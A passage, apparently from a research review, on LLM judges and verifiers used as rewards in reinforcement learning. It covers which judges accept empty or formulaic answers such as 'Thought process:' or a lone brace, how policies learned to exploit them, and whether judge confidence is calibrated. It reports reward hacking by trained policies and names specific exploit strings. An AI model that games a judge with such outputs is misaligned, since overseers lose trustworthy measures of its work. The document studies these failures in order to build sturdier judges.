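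Suppose the judge scores 65 of 100 copied answers, with an average of 0.95, and returns nothing for the other 35. Leaving out the missing scores gives 0.95, while counting them as zero gives 0.62. Readers can't tell from the average alone which rule the developer used. In Nagori's study, the copied answers that got a score would look highly faithful, since they repeat the documents word for word. But Nagori also tested the trained systems on medical questions with known answers, counting only answers that a system had stated itself. Their average accuracy was 21%, down from 51% before training.

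## Which judges accept empty or formulaic answers as correct

Some judges accept empty answers, such as a single punctuation mark, even in one of the easiest judging tasks, which is checking an answer against a known correct one. The judge in this task, usually called a verifier, gets the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and only has to decide whether the two answers match. For the train question, the reference is "1 hour 35 minutes", so the verifier should accept "95 minutes" and reject both "2 hours 15 minutes" and "Thought process:" with nothing after it.

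Developers use language models to check answers because simple programs reject too many correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such programs on maths problems. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but the programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average. For example, a program might reject 45° because the reference gives the angle as π/4.

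*Checking the Checkers* (2026) uses ρ⁺ for a verifier's false-positive rate and ρ⁻ for the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns a reward with probability 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one with probability ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With ρ⁺ = 0.05 and ρ⁻ = 0.14, J is 0.81. If the errors fall evenly on all answers, they weaken the training signal by about a fifth, but correct answers still get a higher average reward than incorrect ones.

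Errors that favour one particular answer are more dangerous. Suppose a verifier accepts "Thought process:" on 80% of problems and the policy can solve only 20% of them. The policy then gets about four times as much reward by always giving that answer as by trying to solve the problems. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested this effect with a program that accepted the correct answer and some chosen wrong strings. The overall false-positive rate stayed fixed, but the number of questions that shared the same wrong string varied. Reward hacking increased as more questions shared a string. The effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model, so it comes from shared weights. Rewarding the string on one question makes the string more likely on the others.

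### Thirteen kinds of empty answer

Huang and colleagues submitted 13 kinds of worthless answer to each of 471 maths problems. These included lone symbols, random characters, single words such as "Correct", claims that a solution had passed a check, and text that imitated instructions to the grader. The table shows how often some of their verifiers accepted these answers.

| Verifier | Trained to verify | Writes reasoning | Accepted, average of all kinds | Accepted, worst kind |
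|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | No | Yes | 23.7% | 77.9% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Yes | Yes | 18.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | No | Yes | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | No | Yes | 12.0% | 37.8% |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | Yes | Yes | 7.7% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | Yes | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | Yes | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| xVerify-3B | Yes | No | 0.4% | 1.1% |
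| xVerify-0.5B | Yes | No | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The two xVerify models accepted almost none of these answers. xVerify is an ordinary language model that generates only "Correct" or "Incorrect", with no explanation first, so in effect it is a token-probability judge that outputs only the more likely verdict. Huang and colleagues call the xVerify models "discriminative" and the others "generative", although both kinds generate text.

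Huang and colleagues give two explanations for the gap. One is that a misleading answer can steer the reasoning a verifier writes, which can't happen if the verifier gives only a verdict. The other is that training a model only to separate correct from incorrect answers teaches it to ignore irrelevant detail. They recommend discriminative verifiers for these reasons.

The averages in the table can hide a serious flaw, because a policy needs only one string that works to exploit a judge. Lyu and colleagues tested individual strings on the same 471 problems. Qwen2.5-7B accepted a lone opening brace on 69% of them, although its average for lone symbols in the earlier test was 8.3%. It accepted "Thought process:" on 86%. xVerify-0.5B again did well, accepting no string on more than 0.4% of problems.

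### Policies trained against these verifiers

Huang and colleagues also used several of the verifiers to train a policy, Qwen2.5-7B. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and the verifier rechecked the answers that the program rejected. To detect reward hacking, they had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint.

With the program alone, the best policy scored 55.0% on average across six maths benchmarks. Adding DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B without fine-tuning raised this to 57.3%. Fine-tuning the same model to verify answers produced R1-Distill-Verifier. On a static test of answers that the program had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the model accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. But the policy trained with R1-Distill-Verifier reached only 55.6% on the benchmarks.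 After about 450 steps, the verifier's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell, because the policy had begun to answer with single symbols or long runs of random characters.

R1-Distill-Verifier also failed on two other training sets. When the policy was trained on harder maths problems, its best average was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the program alone. After training on science questions, its best score on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, was 35.9%, slightly below the 36.4% it scored before training.

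xVerify-3B did much better. Its rewards never differed from GPT-4o's grades by more than 0.004, and the policy's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, had risen to 21.7% by the last reported step. Huang and colleagues treat this run as direct support for discriminative verifiers. But they saw no reward hacking with General-Verifier or the untrained DeepSeek model either, and both of those write reasoning. Only one of their three reasoning verifiers failed, so a single clean run with xVerify can't establish that its format protected it.

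### A policy that learned to write "Thought process:"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found by accident that a judge can accept answers with no content. While they were training a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and nearly all the rest with similar openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these answers as correct.

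The team tested ten such answers: four that were blank or a single punctuation mark, and six openers in four languages. They paired these with questions from five datasets, three in maths and two in general subjects. They prompted general-purpose models to reply with only "YES" or "NO", and to answer "NO" if the solution was unclear or incomplete. Judges trained for the task used their own prompts.

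| Judge | Trained to verify | False-positive rate, average | Worst answer and dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | No | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | No | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | Yes | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | Yes | 9.7% | 87.0% |
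| o1 | No | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | Yes | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-32B | Yes | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM-7B | Yes | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These results are evidence against the idea that a direct verdict protects a judge. The three worst judges in this table gave direct verdicts and wrote no reasoning that an answer could steer. The most resistant judges also gave direct verdicts, so something other than output format explains the difference between the two groups.

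GPT-4o also accepted reworded openers as correct. A close variant of the "step by step" sentence produced false positives on 50% of school arithmetic problems, so blocking a fixed list of phrases won't solve the problem.

### What written reasoning changes

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on four general models with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. They sampled five replies and took the majority verdict. The table gives false-positive rates averaged over the ten empty answers. The last three columns show the maths datasets from easiest to hardest.

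| Judge | Bare verdict, all five datasets | Reasoning and vote, all five | Reasoning: school arithmetic | Reasoning: MATH | Reasoning: AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 40.4% | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 50.9% | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 41.5% | 77.9% | 42.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 69.4% | 96.7% | 82.8% | 57.4% |

Reasoning lowered the average acceptance rate for three of the four judges and more than tripled it for Qwen2.5-7B. On school arithmetic, the share of empty answers that Qwen2.5-7B accepted rose from 13% to 88%. Voting alone can't explain that rise, because it only strengthens whichever verdict is already more common.

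With reasoning, every judge accepted the most empty answers on the easiest maths datasets and the fewest on the hardest. This suggests that the judge solves the problem itself, finds that its own result matches the reference, and answers "YES" without comparing the submitted answer to the reference. It would make this mistake most often on problems it can solve. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 sometimes solved the question instead of making the comparison, and they propose the same mechanism to explain why the largest Qwen models do badly. Nobody has confirmed this explanation by checking which problems each judge can solve.

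*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) describes a related error in student grading. A judge received only the word "solution" as a student's answer and reconstructed a correct justification from the reference material.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows how an empty answer can steer a verifier's reasoning. The reference answer was 0.3, and the policy had submitted only an opening brace. In its reasoning, R1-Distill-Verifier filled in the missing answer itself, reading the brace as the set {0.3}, and accepted it on the grounds that a set with one number is equivalent to that number. In another example, the submission was a long run of random characters. The verifier started to copy them, broke off, and gave a verdict of "equivalent" without any argument, so it's hard to say that the answer had steered the reasoning.

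Removing the question from the prompt should help if judges go wrong by solving the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested this with judges that output only a verdict. Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic, from 79% to 3% on MATH and from 54% to zero on AIME. On NaturalReasoning, which has open-ended questions, it fell only from 62% to 50%. Leaving out the question mainly suits maths, because a judge often needs it to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

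This result also means a judge can make the error without writing anything before its verdict. The hidden state at the verdict token reflects the question and the reference, and a plausible match between them may be enough to push the verdict towards "YES".

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of empty answers in Huang and colleagues' study and 66.8% in Zhao and colleagues' study. Whether the prompt included the question probably explains much of this difference too. Huang and colleagues left the question out for untrained models and told them to reject nonsensical answers, while Zhao and colleagues included it. The two studies also used different sets of empty answers. Leaving out the question doesn't reliably prevent the problem, since Lyu and colleagues also left it out and Qwen2.5-7B still accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems.

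Differences in the prompts also complicate Huang and colleagues' comparison, because the prompts for their trained verifiers included the question and those for the untrained models did not. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted more empty answers than the untrained model it came from (18.8% against 12.3%), but the cause could be the fine-tuning, the added question or both.

### What training for the task changes

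xVerify's training data could also explain its resistance. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, fine-tuned their models on 43,204 labelled answers to questions with definite answers, collected from 15 language models, some of them small and unreliable. The team also rewrote final-answer sentences in more than 1,000 ways, so the models had to find the answer under many wordings. Human annotators were told to mark a response as incorrect if it never settled on a clear answer, or if it was irrelevant and contained the right answer only by coincidence. Training on such labels would probably teach a model to reject responses from which it can extract no answer.

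R1-Distill-Verifier was trained on much narrower data. Its roughly 20,000 training examples were judgments of answers to only 1,000 questions, and all the answers came from one strong reasoning model, so probably few of them weren't serious attempts. The two verifiers differ in format, data and base model, and any of these could explain why only one resisted empty answers.

For ordinary answers, reasoning step by step made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge. In tests by Chen and colleagues, reasoning raised accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% on the main test and lowered it from 96.2% to 95.9% on a test with unfamiliar datasets. It also increased the cost of the main test from $13 to $20.

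Zhao and colleagues give the best evidence on the effect of training, because they tested three judges with the same output format. All three are based on Qwen2.5-7B and answer only "YES" or "NO". Without special training, the model accepted 12.6% of empty answers. Multi-sub RM, which earlier researchers had fine-tuned on 160,000 labelled answers, accepted 1.1%. To build Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 answers to the training data, each cut off after the first sentence, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average…", and labelled them all "NO". This judge accepted 0.1% of empty answers.

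Most of the average improvement therefore came from ordinary training on the task, without the truncated answers. The truncated answers mattered more in the worst cases. On open-ended questions, Multi-sub RM still accepted "Thought process:" 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for Master-RM-7B. None of the ten test answers appeared among the truncated ones, so Master-RM-7B had learned something more general than a list of phrases.

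Qwen2.5-72B labelled the original 160,000 answers, although it accepts two thirds of empty answers as correct. The judge trained on those labels doesn't have this weakness, presumably because most of the labelled answers were real attempts, which Qwen2.5-72B judges well. A developer can apparently train a resistant judge with labels from a vulnerable one, as long as few of the labelled answers trigger the weakness.

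The repair didn't make the judge too strict. Master-RM-7B agreed with human verdicts about as well as Multi-sub RM, with a kappa of 0.90 against 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On VerifyBench, a public test of verifiers, Master-RM-7B was 94.5% accurate and Multi-sub RM was 95.0% accurate. On the harder version, Master-RM-7B scored 84.4% and Multi-sub RM scored 82.5%.

These results support one part of Huang and colleagues' second explanation, that training on correct and incorrect answers makes a judge reject empty ones. The explanation also requires this training to work better for judges that give only a verdict than for judges that also write out their reasoning. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this, because they never used the same answers to train a judge that writes out its reasoning.

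### Judges that reason and still resist

Several judges that write out their reasoning rarely accept worthless answers, even without a repair. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill accepted under 2% of such answers on average. General-Verifier's results were uneven. It nearly always rejected eight of the ten worthless answers that Zhao and colleagues tested, but it accepted a blank space on 67% of MATH problems and "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems. These mixed results suggest that written reasoning is not a general weakness in judges.

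*Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report on ByteDance's reasoning model of the same name, disagrees with Huang and colleagues and argues that detailed reasoning makes a verifier harder to hack. ByteDance replaced a verifier that judged without reasoning with one that reasons at length first. Accuracy rose from 82.7% to 99.3% on one of two measures and from above 98% to above 99% on the other. But accuracy is a poor substitute for a test with empty answers. R1-Distill-Verifier, for example, became more accurate and then collapsed in training.

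Newer models can still have this problem. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models from 2026 with the same prompt and thinking mode off. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each test string on at most 1.5% of problems, while Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single opening brace on 84.7%. Qwen3.6-35B rejected almost everything else, so a test that left out that symbol would have made it look safe.

A judge's size also doesn't reliably predict how often it accepts empty or formulaic answers. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model had the lowest false-positive rate, but its verdicts on real answers barely agreed with human ones (a kappa of 0.10). The rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. With Huang and colleagues' prompt, the rate for the general Qwen2.5 models mostly fell with size, from 6.2% at 1.5 billion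 parameters to 1.2% at 72 billion. The 72-billion model specialised in maths had a rate of 12.0%, ten times that of the general model of the same size. That would fit with a judge that too readily tries to solve the problem, though the study doesn't test this.

The weakness appears in more than one output format. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found in *AdvJudge-Zero* that strings discovered by attacking yes/no judges also raised the scores a 70-billion-parameter model gave on a 1-to-5 scale.

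### A fair test of format alone

To isolate the effect of format, researchers would have to train two verifiers from the same base model on the same questions, answers and labels, including the same number of truncated or empty answers. One would learn to give only a verdict and the other to reason first. Both would need the same prompt, since whether it includes the question can matter more than anything else in these experiments. Each should give one reply per answer so that voting doesn't affect the comparison.

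The two verifiers should also accept correct answers at the same rate, because a judge can reach a false-positive rate of zero by rejecting everything, and the smallest Qwen model came close to doing that. When a verifier outputs only a verdict, researchers can adjust the threshold on the probability of "YES" until both verifiers reject the same share of correct answers. They could then compare the false-positive rates for each string and on average.

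The reasoning verifier would need example explanations for training, which would give it information that the other verifier doesn't get. Researchers could help separate the effect of this information from the effect of writing an explanation by training a third verifier on the same explanations but having it judge without writing one. They would also have to train several policies against each verifier from different random seeds, because one run without reward hacking may only mean that the policy never happened to produce a string that the verifier wrongly accepts.

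## Whether judgments in words are better calibrated

A judge's confidence can come from the gap between two scalar scores, from the probability of a verdict token, or from a probability that the judge states in words, such as "80%". These three measures become miscalibrated for different reasons.

### What each kind of confidence measures

Bradley–Terry training only compares answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this leaves the zero level of the score arbitrary for each prompt, so a score of 1.1 on an easy question needn't mean the same thing as 1.1 on a hard one. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) applied σ to single scores from Skywork-Llama-8B and treated the results as probabilities. These were around 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct.

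The gap between two scores is more meaningful, but its scale can still be wrong. If a judge's scores for the two train answers were three times as large, the gap would grow from 0.3 to 0.9 and the implied confidence from 57% to 71%, with no change in the ranking. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured this kind of calibration on RewardBench 2, where a judge scores four answers and one is best. They converted the scores into probabilities with

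P(answer i is best) = e^(r_i) / Σ e^(r_j)

More accurate judges tended to be better calibrated. The link was weakest for maths and precise instructions, possibly because a small slip there can make an answer completely wrong, so the score is a poorer guide to whether the answer is right.

Training a model for chat tends to push its token probabilities towards 0 and 1, including the probability of a verdict token. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, which show calibration error on multiple-choice questions rising from 0.007 before this training to 0.074 after it. Token probabilities are also hard to get. For GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model, OpenAI returns probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, and none if the model reasons first, while Anthropic doesn't return token probabilities.

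Any judge that writes can state a probability, but that probability is itself generated text, and models tend to produce high, round numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that stated confidence falls mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly in multiples of five. Written marks can also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), the marks two Qwen3 judges gave to candidate solutions to research-level maths problems were concentrated near 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale.

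A judge's stated probability can differ from its token probability by more than rounding. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes research in which a model's internal representations explained variation in its stated confidence that token probabilities didn't. A judge's stated probabilities can therefore be well calibrated when its token probabilities aren't, or the reverse.

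### An explanation narrows the range of marks

Wang and colleagues found that the expected mark usually beats the most likely one. They also tested how writing a brief explanation first changes the judge's marks. The invented figures below illustrate the effect for the train question, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Answer | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | Expected mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no explanation | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 7.10 |
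| Long, no explanation | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 6.80 |
| Short, after an explanation | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 7.02 |
| Long, after an explanation | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 6.99 |

The most likely mark is 7 in every row, so a program that reads only the printed mark would rate the answers equally. The expected mark is higher for the correct answer, by 0.30 without an explanation but only 0.03 with one.

The standard deviation of GPT-4o's marks on RewardBench, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one, or about 0.8 and 0.3 marks on the nine-point scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.101 to 0.060 with an explanation. When judges gave marks and the researchers used the expected mark, judging without an explanation was more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. For judges that rated one answer at a time, dropping the explanation raised accuracy on RewardBench by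 an average of 6.5 points with the expected mark, but by only 1.4 with the most likely mark, which does not use the spread.

The result reversed when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring them. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging, agreed with people on 75% of MT-Bench pairs when it explained itself first and on 33% when it didn't. GPT-4o on RewardBench was the exception, and did slightly better without an explanation. Jayarao and colleagues also had judges choose between two answers, which helps explain why they found small Qwen3 judges about 10 points more accurate with thinking on.

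The missing spread may not be lost. The variance of a mark over all the explanations e that a judge might write has two parts:

Var(mark) = E[Var(mark | e)] + Var(E[mark | e])

The first part is the uncertainty about the mark that remains after the judge has written an explanation. The second is how much the expected mark varies between explanations. Wang and colleagues had each judge write a single explanation, always taking the most likely next token, so their figures include only the first part. Sampling several explanations and averaging the marks would recover some of the second, but would take more computation. *Generative Verifiers* did this with 32 explanations.

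The judges in this study all date from 2024, but later studies have also found an advantage for the expected mark. Denney and DiGiuseppe had models rate 171 countries on 53 democracy indicators and compared the ratings with expert codes. Using the expected level instead of the most likely one raised the correlation from 0.68 to 0.75 for Jev and from 0.59 to 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scores using the whole distribution usually did better.

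The evidence that explanations harm newer judges is weaker. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) told a judge to think step by step before scoring, and its accuracy at picking the best answer fell from 39% to 35%. With 300 prompts, the difference is about 12 choices, which could easily be chance.

The narrowing itself has more support. Xu's gpt-oss-120b judge gave its verdict a probability close to 1 once it had written its reasoning. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that token probabilities exceed 0.999 when a judge returns its verdict in a structured format. For three Qwen3.5 judges, wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. A right verdict had the higher probability in 32% to 49% of comparisons with a wrong one, where 50% is chance. Neither study compared the same judge with and without its reasoning,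 so the reasoning may not be the only cause of the narrowing.

### Two studies of stated and token probabilities

Landesberg compared the two kinds of probability using GPT-5 as the judge on 490 pairs of chatbot answers. In one condition, the judge had to output "A" or "B", and Landesberg took the probability of "A" from the tokens. In the other, the prompt asked the judge for the probability that A was better. The table groups the replies by the probability they gave and shows how often A was better according to the reference labels.

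| Probability given to A | Stated, average | A was better | Token, average | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The average gap was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Unlike the usual calibration error, this average weights every row equally, regardless of how many pairs it contains. That probably made the token probabilities look better calibrated, because most of them fell in the top and bottom rows, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37.

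Denney and DiGiuseppe found much better calibration for some token probabilities. Their models read two survey answers about how interest rates are set and chose the one that showed more knowledge. The researchers compared these choices with 460 human judgments of 243 pairs. The table also gives the calibration error on the democracy indicators, where the models were given only a country's name and had to rely on their training.

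| Model | Survey pairs, single calls | Survey pairs, both orders averaged | Democracy indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.011 | 0.049 | 0.152 |
| Jev | 0.071 | 0.109 | 0.057 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.390 |

Qwen is probably less well calibrated than the error of 0.011 suggests, because with 460 judgments, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model an error of roughly 0.03. Still, Qwen's token probabilities were clearly very different from GPT-5's in Landesberg's test.

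Differences between the models explain much of the conflict between the two studies. On the question of which of two political parties was more right-wing, 74% of GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16% of Qwen's. Both studies therefore found extreme token probabilities in an OpenAI model, and Qwen is the exception.

GPT-6 Luna also did better when it wrote its probabilities out. On a task classifying terrorist attacks by type, its stated probabilities were better calibrated than Jev's, but its token probabilities were worse than Jev's on all eight tasks that compared them in single calls. Qwen's stated probabilities on the same classification task were worse than Jev's. This suggests that asking for a number helps mainly when a model's token probabilities are extreme. Denney and DiGiuseppe didn't collect both kinds of probability on the same items, so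 Landesberg's test is the cleaner comparison, but it covers only one model.

The task also matters, since Qwen's error was far larger on the democracy indicators than on the survey pairs. Averaging over the two orders helped GPT-6 Luna but hurt the other two. When a judge gives an answer 0.9 in one order and 0.6 in the other, the average is 0.75. When the two orders favour different answers, the average is even closer to 0.5. Averaging can therefore only lower a judge's average confidence, while its accuracy often barely changes. This corrects an overconfident judge but makes a well-calibrated one underconfident.

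An explanation before the verdict can't account for the conflict, because neither study let the judge write one before the token probability was read. It might explain why Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities were good here while those from the Qwen3.5 judges in *VERDI*, which reasoned first, were misleading. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the choice of measure can also change which kind of confidence looks better, even for the same answers.

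Badly calibrated words can still be useful. Landesberg also asked for a 95% confidence interval around each score, and these intervals contained the reference value only 74% of the time. But wide intervals marked the prompts on which a better judge would help most. Sending the quarter of prompts with the widest intervals to a better judge captured 26% of the possible gain, compared with 5% when the prompts were chosen by the gap between the top two scores.

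### Training a judge to be calibrated

The cheapest method leaves the judge alone and corrects its probabilities afterwards. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a standard correction called Platt scaling:

r = σ(a·log[p/(1 − p)] + b)

Here p is the judge's probability that an answer is correct, and a and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples. The judge was a typed decision model built on Qwen3.8-27B by FuturixAI, where both researchers work. They fitted the correction to 1,024 maths answers from other models and got a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, which lowers a probability of 0.80 to 0.71. For a token-probability judge built on the same Qwen model, they got a = 0.72 and b = −0.80, which lowers 0.80 to 0.55.

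A correction fitted to one subject may not suit another. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied corrections fitted to maths to science, general knowledge, instruction following and code, calibration error fell in all four subjects for the decision model and rose in all four for the token-probability judge. Code remained difficult even for the decision model. Before any correction, only 74% of the coding answers it scored above 0.9 were right, perhaps because a judge that reads a program without running it can't detect every failure.

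The researchers applied the same correction to a scalar judge, using 100 labels for each benchmark. They compared Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On single answers, the scalar judge scored 0.217 and the decision model 0.184. On RM-Bench's preference pairs, the scalar judge did much better, scoring 0.079 against the decision model's 0.160. The correction worked best when the scalar judge was comparing two answers, which is the task it was trained to do.

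Other methods change the judge itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained judges to reproduce disagreement between people. If three of five annotators prefer answer A and two prefer B, ordinary training treats A as simply correct, while this method sets a target of 0.6 and 0.4. The loss combines both:

L = α·Σ p·log(p/q) + (1 − α)·CE

The sum compares the human shares p with the judge's probabilities q, and CE is the ordinary loss for the most popular label. Five people give only a rough estimate of what people in general think, so the researchers also shift the human shares slightly in the least favourable direction before each training step. This makes the judge robust to noisy labels, which is different from being robust to answers a policy has learned to write for it.

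A scalar judge can represent doubt if it returns a distribution over rewards instead of one number. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) learns a flexible distribution of this kind and presents an older model by Thurstone as a special case. In Thurstone's model each reward has a mean u and a standard deviation s, and

P(answer 1 preferred) = Φ((u₁ − u₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

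where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 0.3 gives a confidence of 86% if both standard deviations are 0.2, but only 58% if both are 1. An ordinary scalar head can't make this distinction, because the same gap always gives the same confidence.

Developers can also train stated probabilities directly. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, describe an earlier method called RLCR, which adds a Brier penalty to a model's reward. If the model is right with probability p and states a confidence c, its expected penalty is

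p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

The penalty is smallest when c = p, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. RLCR trains models that answer questions, but the same penalty would work for a judge whose verdicts developers can check.

### Why a calibrated judge can still be exploited

Calibration concerns the size of a judge's probabilities, but a policy learns mostly from their order, which Platt scaling with a positive a never changes. In the train example, a token-probability judge gave the short correct answer 0.62 and the long wrong one 0.71. The first correction above would change these to 0.49 and 0.59. The wrong answer would still score higher, and with only these two answers, GRPO would still give it an advantage of +1.

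A judge can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless as a reward. If the policy solves 30% of its attempts at one problem and 90% at another, a judge that gives every attempt at the first 0.30 and every attempt at the second 0.90 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate good attempts from bad ones at the same problem. Landesberg found a milder version of this in GPT-5. Across all prompts, its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47, largely because it gave higher scores on prompts where the answers were generally good. When it had to pick the best of four answers to the same prompt, it achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice.

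Calibration helps if the training algorithm preserves the size of the differences between rewards. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the judge gives two answers probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, their advantages are +0.02 and −0.02, so an uncertain judgment has little effect on the policy. Standard GRPO would give the same answers advantages of +1 and −1.

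The deeper problem is that calibration is a property of a judge and a set of answers together. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) gives the formal condition:

E_ν[Y | q(Z)] = q(Z)

Here Z is a comparison drawn from a reference set ν, q(Z) is the judge's probability, and Y is 1 if people agree and 0 if they don't. The equation isn't guaranteed to hold for comparisons from outside ν.

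Suppose a judge gives 100 test answers a probability of 0.80. Ninety are ordinary answers, of which 78 are correct, and ten are padded and confident, of which 2 are correct. Since 80 of the 100 are correct, the judge is perfectly calibrated at that probability. Now suppose training changes the mix to ten ordinary answers and ninety padded ones. If each kind is correct as often as before, only about 27 of the 100 are correct, but the judge still gives them all 0.80.

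Choosing answers by score alone wouldn't make the judge miscalibrated, as long as it is calibrated at every score and the answers are independent draws from the original set. The miscalibration comes from a change in which answers receive each score. A test set can also miss a flaw that is rare at first. If a worthless string makes up one in 10,000 test answers and the judge always gives it 0.99, the string adds at most about 0.0001 to the calibration error. A policy that learns to write only that string raises the error to 0.99.

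A policy doesn't have to find the judge's preferences by blind search. Zhang, Shan and colleagues showed a language model a few examples and asked it to predict how another model would rate the first model's answers. Its predictions were well above chance before any training for the task.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration while a policy was training, which is rarely done. Over 100 steps on maths problems, the corrected decision model had a calibration error of 0.074 on the policy's own answers, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The corrected token-probability judge had an error of 0.141. The two policies scored 76.8% and 75.5% respectively on a maths benchmark, a difference that could be chance, so nearly halving the calibration error brought no clear gain in this experiment.

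The run was also short, with 25,600 answers from one small policy. The verifier that collapsed in Huang and colleagues' tests did so only after about 450 steps. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained on problems that the policy usually failed, the decision model became overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28 when 17% of the answers were correct. This run showed no sign of reward hacking either, so harder questions were enough to make the calibration worse.

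They propose to refit the correction on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. That should repair the probabilities, but it wouldn't necessarily remove an incentive to exploit the judge. In the example with 100 answers, a refitted correction would lower every 0.80 to about 0.27, for ordinary and padded answers alike. The judge would be calibrated again, but the policy would still get the same reward for a padded answer that is usually wrong as for an ordinary one that is usually right.

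## What a model in training learns to exploit in each kind of judge

Static tests measure how often a judge accepts bad answers that researchers have chosen, but a policy can exploit the judge only with answers it sometimes writes. The tests are also small compared with a training run. A policy that writes 256 answers at each of 300 steps writes 76,800 in all. If one in 5,000 of its answers triggers a flaw in the judge, a test on 500 of them will probably miss the flaw, but the policy would write about 15 such answers during training even if rewards didn't make them more common.

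### Which flaw a policy exploits first

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, the expected number of rewarded bad answers per training step, predicts which flaw a policy will exploit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on maths problems, with one of seven verifiers as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as lone symbols, empty openers and bare claims of correctness. A separate program checked which answers were correct but did not affect the reward.

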